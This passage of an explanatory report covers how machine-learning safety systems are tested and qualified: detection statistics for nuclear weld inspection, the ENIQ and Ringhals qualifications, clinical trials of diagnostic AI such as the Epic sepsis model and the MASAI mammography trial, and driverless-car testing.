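| Misses allowed | Flaws needed for 90% detection at 95% confidence | Chance that a system with 98% detection passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 93% |

A system could pass and still miss one flaw in ten, a rate far higher than 10⁻³. Cracks often grow slowly enough for a later inspection to catch them, but the chance of missing a crack twice is not necessarily one in a hundred. EPRI describes a US plant where analysts missed or misjudged flaws in several successive inspections.

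### Probability-of-detection curves

Large flaws are easier to find than small ones, so a single detection rate depends on the sizes in the test. A probability-of-detection curve shows the rate at each size. Testers record each flaw as a hit or a miss and fit a curve, commonly one in which the odds of detection rise with a power of the flaw's size:

odds of detection = (a ÷ a₅₀)ᵇ

Here a is the flaw's depth, a₅₀ is the depth at which the system finds half of the flaws, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. With a₅₀ = 2 mm and b = 3.17, the curve gives these rates:

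| Depth of flaw | 1 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm | 4 mm | 6 mm | 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 10% | 50% | 78% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The testers then draw a confidence band around the curve. A safety claim should use the depth at which the lower edge of the band reaches 90 per cent, which will be somewhat more than 4 mm. Engineers can compare this depth with the smallest flaw that the inspection has to catch.

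The mix of sizes also affects the 29-flaw test. The system in this example passes 4.7 per cent of the time if all 29 flaws are 4 mm deep, but 30 per cent of the time if 20 are 8 mm deep and nine are 4 mm. A dutyholder who wants to claim 90 per cent detection at 4 mm therefore needs 29 flaws of about that size, or a fitted curve. The American defence handbook on such tests, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), also covers false calls and failures during a demonstration.

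A neural network can violate the curve's main assumption, that larger flaws are easier to find. It may miss a large flaw because nothing in its training data looked similar.

### Europe's rules for machine learning

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) brings together operators, inspection companies and qualification bodies. Its method combines a technical justification (a written argument with evidence) with practical trials on specimens. According to *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007), the result is generally a statement on whether there is "high confidence" that the inspection will perform as required, rather than a failure rate.

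Conventional qualification tests the procedure in open trials, where candidates may know the flaws, and the operator in blind trials. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a single blind trial for both in machine-learning systems, because the operator has less influence on the result. The supplier must stop the model learning before the trial. Passing may require detecting every flaw at or above the target size, and the trial may include smaller flaws to show the system's margin. ENIQ advises testers to consider kinds of flaw that were rare in the training data as possible worst cases, along with those that are physically hard to detect. The technical justification must describe the training data and show that the model has not merely memorised them.

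ENIQ wants qualification however the model is used, even if only as a second opinion, because its answers may sway analysts. EPRI (2025) tells utilities they need no qualification to use its tool as a backup when overseeing an inspection. The two positions are compatible if the qualified analysts finish before they see the tool's output.

ENIQ also proposes monitoring false calls in service, because it expects a rise in them to be the first sign of trouble. Most of the metal is sound, so a model that meets unfamiliar data has many more opportunities to raise a false call than to miss a flaw. American experiments have since produced a clear exception to this expectation.

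### From field trials to Ringhals

EPRI developed a model with the Finnish company Trueflaw for the openings in a reactor's lid through which the control-rod tubes pass. Inspecting one lid produces about four miles of data, nearly all of it showing sound metal. The model flags suspicious stretches, and a qualified analyst decides what they are. EPRI reported four tests in 2022:

| Test | Data | Share of data flagged | Result |
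|---|---|---|---|
| Past inspections | Plant where analysts had repeatedly missed or misjudged flaws | 13% | Flagged every flawed region |
| New reactor lid | 65 openings before service | Under 1% | Tested false flags only |
| Field trial | 78 openings at a working plant | 2% | Same findings as the qualified inspectors |
| Mock qualification | More than five times the usual test data | 13–59% | Flagged every flawed region |

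The mock qualification gives the best evidence that the model can detect flaws, because EPRI knew where the flaws were. The high flag rates in that test are less worrying because the specimens contained far more flaws than a real lid. The field trial mainly shows how much work the model saves. The model cut the data for review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet, but the qualified inspectors' findings were the only reference, so the trial would not have revealed a crack that both they and the model missed.

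Sweden requires plants to use qualified inspection systems on their most important components. The Ringhals plant wanted a machine-learning model to screen all the data before any analyst saw them. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes a two-stage test. The model first had to flag every flaw in the blind specimens. Analysts then took their own test with the flags and full access to the data, and all of them passed. According to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification, and the first use was on 3 June.

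In that first outage, the analysts did not trust the model, so they reviewed all the data themselves. Within days they were confident that it was not missing anything, and in the next outage they relied on it from the start. A few days of agreement is weak evidence about rare misses, so most of the evidence has to come from the blind test. EPRI Journal does not give the number of flaws in that test, which affects how much a good score would show. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect score on ten flaws supports a detection rate of at least 74 per cent, and a perfect score on 59 supports at least 95 per cent.

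EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the model had qualified for Ringhals 3 and 4 and was supporting oversight at three American plants, where NRC staff had watched it in use. American rules were changing more slowly. In January 2025, a proposed revision of Appendix VIII to cover machine learning had no ballot date (Orihuela and Swain, *NDE-related Action Items*, 2025). A year later, NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) still included a talk on developing a qualification protocol for AI. American regulators have supported uses that keep an analyst involved, but fully automatic analysis would need much more evidence and changes to the rules.

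### What the American laboratories found

Two US national laboratories tested another Trueflaw model for the NRC, this one for welds that join different metals, which scatter sound and are harder to inspect. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* that the April 2025 version found 92.5 per cent of the flaws and missed three, which implies about 40 flaws. The 95 per cent bounds ran from 81 to 99 per cent, so the result does not support a claim of 90 per cent detection. A test with three misses would need 76 flaws to support that claim. Precision was 0.44, so more than half of the indications that counted were false calls.

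Elen also reported, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, that a newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. Lowering a detector's threshold would have the same effect, so the perfect score alone does not show that the model got better at recognising flaws. A regulator would need to compare the two versions at the same false-call rate.

The laboratories also trained their own models. They trained one network on a steel plate with four saw cuts, a cheap substitute for cracks, then tested it on a section of pipe with three real fatigue cracks grown by heating and cooling. It missed the cracks in all 128 images that showed them, although one crack extended through two-thirds of the wall. It classified all 352 images of sound metal correctly. Its accuracy was 73 per cent, and its false-call rate, which ENIQ would use as the early warning,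 was zero.

A network trained on the same plate recognised 262 of 270 flaw images from a different pipe section, which contained both cracks and saw cuts, and raised no false calls. These images come from a handful of flaws and are not independent tests, so neither result gives a usable detection rate. Together, the results show that performance on one specimen can be a poor guide to performance on another.

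### Scarce flaws and worn-out tests

Real cracks are rare because operators work to prevent them and repair or replace cracked components. *Tekoäly tarkastuksissa* (Virkkunen, 2025), a set of slides by someone who worked on the Ringhals model, lists a shortage of both data and flaws among the difficulties of that inspection. EPRI had real examples only of cracks that ran along the tubes, so it created examples of cracks around them with "virtual flaw" software, which inserts modified flaw signals into recorded scans. The model later flagged flaws of both kinds in the mock qualification, which is evidence that the synthetic examples helped.

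Synthetic flaws are a poor substitute for real ones in the final test. If the same software generates both the training and test flaws, the model can pass by learning patterns specific to that software. Developers can use synthetic flaws freely in training if the test contains flaws from another source, preferably including some from components retired from plants.

Retests are a further problem because software that fails can be resubmitted the next day with a lower threshold, or after retraining on data chosen to fix the failure, whereas an inspector who fails has only a vague memory of the specimens and has to practise. During the 2022 field trial, EPRI retrained its model on site with three files from the previous outage, which cut the share of data flagged from 5 to 2 per cent before the inspection began. EPRI recognises that such retraining would invalidate a qualification.

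A developer can pass by retaking the test, even without making any important change to the model. A model with a true detection rate of 90 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance of finding 29 out of 29 flaws. If it may try five times, with 29 new flaws each time, its chance of passing at least once is about 21 per cent. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, each attempt needs 44 flaws. If the organisers reuse the same flaws, no simple formula applies, because the developer can use each result to adjust the model to those flaws, and eventually the test measures little besides that adjustment.

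Test organisers can keep specimens from becoming familiar too quickly. They can report only a pass or a fail, not the flaws the model missed. They can limit the number of attempts, record all of them and draw a new selection of specimens each time. EPRI has more than 700 mockups to draw from. Once a specimen becomes too familiar, the organisers can release it for training and make another.

Qualification bodies also have to protect the recorded data, because one copied file would reveal a whole specimen. Under EPRI's proposed procedure, the developer hands over a frozen model and the qualification body runs it on its own data, so the data never leave the custodian. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face-recognition software in this way.

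### Who should hold the test

Developers can assemble test data cheaply and know their system's weak points, but they gain from an easy test and can look at the answers. Even an industry body may be involved in both development and testing. At Ringhals, EPRI helped to develop the model and also supplied the specimens, because the plant had none of its own. The Swedish body reviewed and approved those specimens and judged the results. This is a real safeguard, but it does not establish whether the developers had seen the same specimens before. According to Virkkunen's slides, the model found every flaw in a set of qualification data in 2021, and a regulator should ask whether any of those flaws appeared again in the blind test.

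An independent laboratory has less to gain from a pass. The NRC's laboratories own their specimens and did not build the Trueflaw models they tested. They published the models' misses and false calls. Finland leaves its qualification scheme to a certification company, Kiwa, whose *Finnish Methodology for Qualification of PSI/ISI NDT-Inspection Systems* (2026) has sections on the security of blind-trial materials and on appeals. A measurement institute such as NIST can apply the same statistical methods in many industries, but it would still need nuclear engineers to judge whether a specimen's cracks resemble those in a plant.

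Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and suppliers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article does not require anybody to hold a secret test set, so a supplier could declare a figure from its own data. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology and benchmarking authorities. The Act as adopted applies the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. An amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025 would move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

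The regulator could hold the test, which would keep the test away from suppliers and dutyholders. The objection is that a regulator loses its independence by designing the test. If a system passed and then missed a crack, the regulator would be investigating its own test. Suppliers would also have reason to treat a pass as proof of safety, although in Britain the dutyholder must show that the system is safe. But a regulator that is not involved in testing may not be able to recognise a bad test.

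American practice is a middle course in which the regulator requires the test but does not run it. The NRC drafted a qualification document in 1984, but industry representatives persuaded it to let ASME's committees write the rules, which the NRC later made compulsory. EPRI holds the specimens, while the NRC pays its own laboratories to test commercial products and learn how they fail. In Britain, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), on a project that included AI for reading weld radiographs, assigns any later regulatory decision to an independent team. Separating the staff helps prevent inspectors from favouring a system they helped to shape, but it helps less if the regulator wrote the test, because the second team would still be judging its own organisation's work.

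ONR could avoid that by specifying the flaw sizes, the confidence level and the limit on false calls, and leaving an independent body to make and guard the specimens. ONR's inspectors could cut open a few retired specimens to check that the flaws match the answer key.

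## Clinical trials of diagnostic systems against current practice

Cancers, fractures and infections are common, and a case that a hospital misses often comes to light later, when the patient falls ill. Medical researchers can therefore test diagnostic software on many real cases and compare it with what doctors already do. Weld-inspection tests, by contrast, use flaws made in a workshop, because real cracks are rare. The table lists the four main kinds of medical test, each slower and more expensive than the one above it.

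| Test | What researchers do | What it adds | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the model on stored scans or records, often from the hospital that supplied the training data | A first estimate of accuracy | Whether the model works elsewhere |
| External validation | Run it on data from a hospital that had no part in its development | The effect of other scanners, patients and working habits | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
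| Silent trial | Run it on current patients and hide its output from staff | Performance on live data and the real rate of false alarms | How staff respond to it |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients at random to care with or without it | The effect on decisions, workload and health | Rare harms, and results at other sites |

### Stored scans and new hospitals

These studies often report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a system flags, the same quantity as recall in object detection. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

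Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, pooled 44 studies of software that looks for fractures on CT scans. Average sensitivity was 0.94 when teams tested on scans from their own hospital and 0.85 on scans from elsewhere, so the software missed 15 fractures in every 100 instead of 6. The sensitivity of commercial products ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. The 0.94 and 0.85 averages come from different models and patients, so they do not show how much sensitivity any one model loses at a new hospital.

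*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022) compares how 86 algorithms performed on their original data and on outside data. Such comparisons often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on outside data, and 21 lost at least 0.10. No feature of the studies predicted which algorithms would lose most, so a buyer has to test an algorithm at the new site to learn how well it works there.

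*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, found a smaller median loss in AUC, about 0.03, but only six of the 318 records it screened were included. One of the six models, which looks for neck fractures, kept its sensitivity when used on a group of older patients, but its specificity fell from 94 to 70 per cent. Among 100 people without a fracture, that means 30 false alarms instead of 6. The study of this model had only 50 patients without a fracture, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

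### A sepsis alert that hospitals adopted before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021.

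Researchers ran the sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. It sent alerts in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of the sepsis cases. This is the most useful figure for a hospital because it measures how much the model added to existing care.

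Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 when a University of Michigan team tested it, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model was credited with predicting sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores made after a clinician had acted.

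Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the first version's at every site. But the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

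The 60 per cent also excludes patients whose sepsis began before the model could score them reliably. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases began before a reliable score was possible, and counting them as misses reduces the share caught there to about 42 per cent.

As with the crane, the result depends on what is counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Taking each patient's highest score before sepsis began gave an AUC of 0.86. Counting every score separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees through a shift, gave 0.62.

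Wong and colleagues note that more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported a poor result for it.

### Silent trials and the people around the model

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but they had to test the second while it was sending alerts because the hospitals depended on them. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders. An alert could therefore cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis, making the prediction appear correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

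A silent trial avoids the problem because nobody acts on the output. It also shows whether the software receives the data it needs in time. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) whose results the researchers used to choose settings and prepare a clinical safety case. Practice varies, and according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* there are no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international group, Project CANAIRI, is writing guidelines and that its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

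Running a system silently cannot show how staff will respond to its output. They may trust it too much and stop checking for themselves, or ignore it after too many false alarms. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. In the fracture studies, the software alone did slightly better than unaided clinicians, but giving clinicians its output brought little further improvement. At Ringhals, the analysts' trust in the same model changed from one outage to the next. To measure such effects, researchers have to show staff the output and compare the results with ordinary practice.

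### The MASAI trial

The largest completed trial of this kind is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, or MASAI, which ran in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. The researchers asked whether software could safely direct most scans to one reader.

In a mammography trial, 105,934 women at four sites were randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. Every scan had at least one human reader, so the trial tested a way of dividing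 work between people and software, and its result does not apply to the software alone.

An early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women checked that the AI group was not missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other, with false positives at 1.5 per cent in both. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent less reading. Most of this reduction comes from the scoring rule. If one scan in ten scores 10, and only those scans are read twice, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200.

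Less reading would not be an improvement if the remaining reader missed more cancers, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

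| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of real cancers, so most of the extra ones would either have surfaced after the two years or never have caused harm. Detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small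 and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should help to settle the question, since earlier detection should mean fewer cancers later in the AI group.

### Non-inferiority and its margin

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, a design that tests whether a new method is at most a stated margin worse than the old one. Researchers use it when the new method has some other advantage, here less reading. A finding of "no significant difference" does not show non-inferiority, because a trial with very few patients will almost always produce that result.

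The MASAI researchers set the non-inferiority margin at 20 per cent more interval cancers. The ratio of the AI group's interval-cancer rate to the other group's was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. The best estimate is a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, but the trial did not establish a reduction because the confidence interval includes 1.

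A margin of 20 per cent of the standard rate allows about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Somebody has to judge whether a 44 per cent reduction in reading workload justifies that risk, which is not a statistical question. With a 15 per cent margin, the trial would not have shown non-inferiority on the same data. It would also have missed the 20 per cent margin if the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, because the upper confidence limit would have risen to about 1.21, above the 1.20 allowed.

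The size of the trial explains this fragility. Because there were so few interval cancers, the AI group's observed result had to be at least 11 per cent better than the other group's to show that AI was not 20 per cent worse. If the two methods were equally good, a trial of this size would pass only about 23 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would have required roughly 270,000 women in each group.

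Margins can also compound from one trial to the next. If four successive products each missed 20 per cent more cancers than their predecessor, and each passed a trial against that predecessor, the last would miss about twice as many as the original method. A regulator can prevent this by requiring a trial of every new product against the original method.

### EDITH and other recent trials

Britain began its own trial of AI reading, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, rather than adopting the technology on the basis of MASAI. In *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, NHS England says it expects nearly 700,000 women to take part at 30 sites over three years, at a cost of £10 million. Women receive the usual invitation and may opt out of the trial.

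MASAI left British screening services with unanswered questions. It covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The Swedish researchers also followed women for two years, whereas Britain screens women every three years, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow.

EDITH randomly assigns women to three groups. One group receives standard double reading. In the other two, according to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer Earlier*, at least one specialist reads every scan and a second specialist reads those with a high likelihood of cancer. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that the software grades the scan before the specialist in one of these groups and after the specialist in the other. Comparing the two could show whether seeing the software's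 grade first changes what specialists notice. The researchers tested four AI systems for accuracy before the trial, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*.

Other researchers have added software without removing a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a scan with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This design keeps the radiologists' readings independent but does not reduce the amount they read. Studies without random assignment have also reported gains, and the European panel cites increases of 17 and 18 per cent in cancers found. These studies are weaker evidence because the scans or clinics that use the software may differ from those that do not.

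The EDITH researchers will share their results with the British government and screening services, which will use them to decide whether to adopt AI reading. The European panel has already concluded that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future screening, though it acknowledged that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

### What regulators required before approval

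Most AI devices reached the market with much less evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises nearly all of them through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that this route does not require prospective testing on people. The comparison device may itself have had little testing, so a series of products can be authorised on weak evidence.

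In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

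Of the 34 trials, 30 were prospective and nine had fewer than 100 participants. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. The trial counts are probably too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries. Their list contains no trial known to have run solely in one country other than the United States, so it appears to omit MASAI, although the software in that trial, Transpara, has FDA authorisation.

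A device with no registered trial may still have been tested. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that 505 of 903 AI-enabled devices had some clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, and of the 305 whose summaries described how the data were collected, 252 used only retrospective data. Six devices had a randomised trial.

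By November 2024, manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, either to correct or to withdraw them. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation and that most involved products without clinical validation. This doesn't show that missing validation caused the recalls, which also depend on how widely hospitals use a device and how closely they monitor it.

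Requiring a trial before every approval would also delay approvals. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final result, and a manufacturer that updates its software in that time has to argue that the result still applies to the new version.

### Why reactors and aircraft cannot copy this model

Researchers could draw a conclusion from MASAI because breast screening fails often enough for them to count the failures. Even with two radiologists reading the scans, 26 per cent of the cancers in the comparison group surfaced between screenings. Doctors could probably have seen only 20 to 30 per cent of such cancers on the earlier scan, but that is still many misses to study.

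Suppose a reactor protection system fails once in 10,000 demands and faces one demand a year. A comparison as precise as MASAI's needs about 90 failures in each group, or 900,000 years of reactor operation, which would take a fleet of 400 reactors 2,250 years. At the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, 90 failures would take 90 billion flight hours. Regulators also would not accept a trial that had to wait for accidents, whereas in MASAI a radiologist still read every woman's scan.

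MASAI compared a new method with an existing one that misses cancers, and matching it was enough. A reactor's safety case, by contrast, has to justify an absolute failure rate, so matching the old equipment helps only if someone has already justified that equipment's rate.

Silent running transfers better to the crane. The dutyholder could leave the old fence in place, record when the camera would have stopped the load, and learn how often it raises false alarms in real weather. The dutyholder would learn less about misses, because with fifty demands a year, a full year without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about 5.8 per cent per demand, at 95 per cent confidence.

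Randomisation can also work where people use a model's advice and errors are common enough to measure. A utility could assign qualified weld analysts at random to inspect the same mockups with or without the model, then compare flaws found, false calls and time taken. If analysts with the model missed flaws that the others found, the utility would have evidence of over-trust before anyone relied on the model in a plant.

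## Road trials of driverless vehicles, from simulation to service

Road crashes, like cancers missed at screening, are common enough to count. Deaths are much rarer, so estimating how often a driverless car will kill someone is closer to estimating how often a reactor protection system will fail. Developers collect evidence in stages. They run the driving software in simulation, then drive the car on a closed track, then on public roads with a trained driver ready to take over, and finally with nobody at the wheel. Each stage is more realistic than the one before, and from the third onwards the public bears some of the risk.

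### Generating scenarios in simulation

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. They acknowledge that the system may not match commercial ones. Its operating domain was daytime driving on city streets with a 30 mph limit, in sunny or cloudy weather.

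The first test covered 14 driving skills, such as following another car or responding to a pedestrian. The researchers generated the scenarios for each skill in three steps:

1. They described the situation with a few numbers. When another car cuts in, these are its distance ahead and its speed relative to the test car.
2. They measured how those numbers vary in real traffic, using 11,701 cut-ins from a public data set of recorded driving.
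3. They calculated how hard the test car would have to brake in each case and compared this with how hard people brake. They then sampled cases of low, medium and high risk, most densely at high risk.

Each case ran three times, and a collision in any run meant failure. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk in 79 per cent of runs. It passed the crosswalk test with no collisions in 150 runs, but in six of them it drove into the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it. A regulator who saw only the pass or fail results would not know about those near misses.

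The skills correspond to types of collision that made up 63.3 per cent of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. That figure does not measure how much of the variety within each type the test covered, so a regulator needs a list of the situations that can arise in the operating domain and a list of the values tested in each.

Both lists contain only what somebody thought of. In the second test, the software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town among simulated drivers who behaved differently each time. Ordinary traffic would have made this slow, because human drivers crash only about three times per million miles. The researchers therefore made the simulated drivers do dangerous things more often and corrected for it with importance sampling, which weights each crash by how likely its cause is in reality:

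weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the simulator

If a reckless turn happens in one of every 10,000 real encounters but one of every ten simulated ones, each simulated crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Any error in the real probabilities produces a corresponding error in the estimated average.

Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed a fault that no list had included. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

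### Validating the simulator

Simulator results are only as reliable as the simulator's match with real traffic. Liu and colleagues checked this match by running their simulated traffic without the added danger. It produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled Ann Arbor's records.

This is good evidence that the simulated people crash about as often as real ones. It is weaker evidence about their ordinary behaviour, because the researchers had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation. It is no evidence about the car's sensors, because the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every object. Autoware's crash rate therefore includes crashes caused by bad decisions but not those caused by a camera failing to see a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues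 describe the gap between simulation and reality as one of the greatest challenges in this kind of testing.

They also drove a real car running Autoware around the Mcity track while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. The crashes were consistent with those in simulation, but the researchers do not give a crash rate for the track. They again bypassed the part of the software that interprets sensor data.

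A regulator can ask a developer to run the same scenarios in simulation and on the track and compare each pair. The size of the simulation's error determines which simulated results a safety case can use. If simulated stopping distances can be wrong by a metre, a simulated stop half a metre short of a dummy does not show that the real car would stop in time, but a simulated stop five metres short would still be convincing.

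### Track tests and safety drivers

Track tests add real brakes, tyres and sensors, but they allow few runs. At Mcity the researchers sent a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software towards robot platforms that carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The car passed all ten cases. Under the rule for failure-free trials, ten passes support a failure rate of at most 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to that mix of cases. Track tests can show that a car can perform a manoeuvre, and they can be used to check a simulator, but they include too few runs to establish a useful failure rate.

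Trials on public roads expose the software to unplanned situations, but the trained safety driver also prevents crashes, so the crash record reflects the driver and the software together. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that cars with a safety driver crashed in San Francisco about as often as human-driven cars, which is weak evidence of how safe the software is alone.

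Developers can simulate what would have happened if the safety driver had not stepped in. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo, the Alphabet company that now runs the largest American robotaxi service, drove with trained operators. The only time its software ran into the back of another vehicle was in simulation, after a car cut in and immediately braked. Results from trials with safety drivers therefore depend partly on the simulator. According to the paper, the mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the frequency of minor collisions, which are much more common than severe ones.

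### The 275-million-mile calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. American traffic deaths ran at about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

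Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The mileage alone does not show this, because the calculation assumes no deaths and Waymo does not publish a separate count of them. With one death the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and with two to 578 million. Even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 23 per cent chance of driving 271.3 million miles without a death. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

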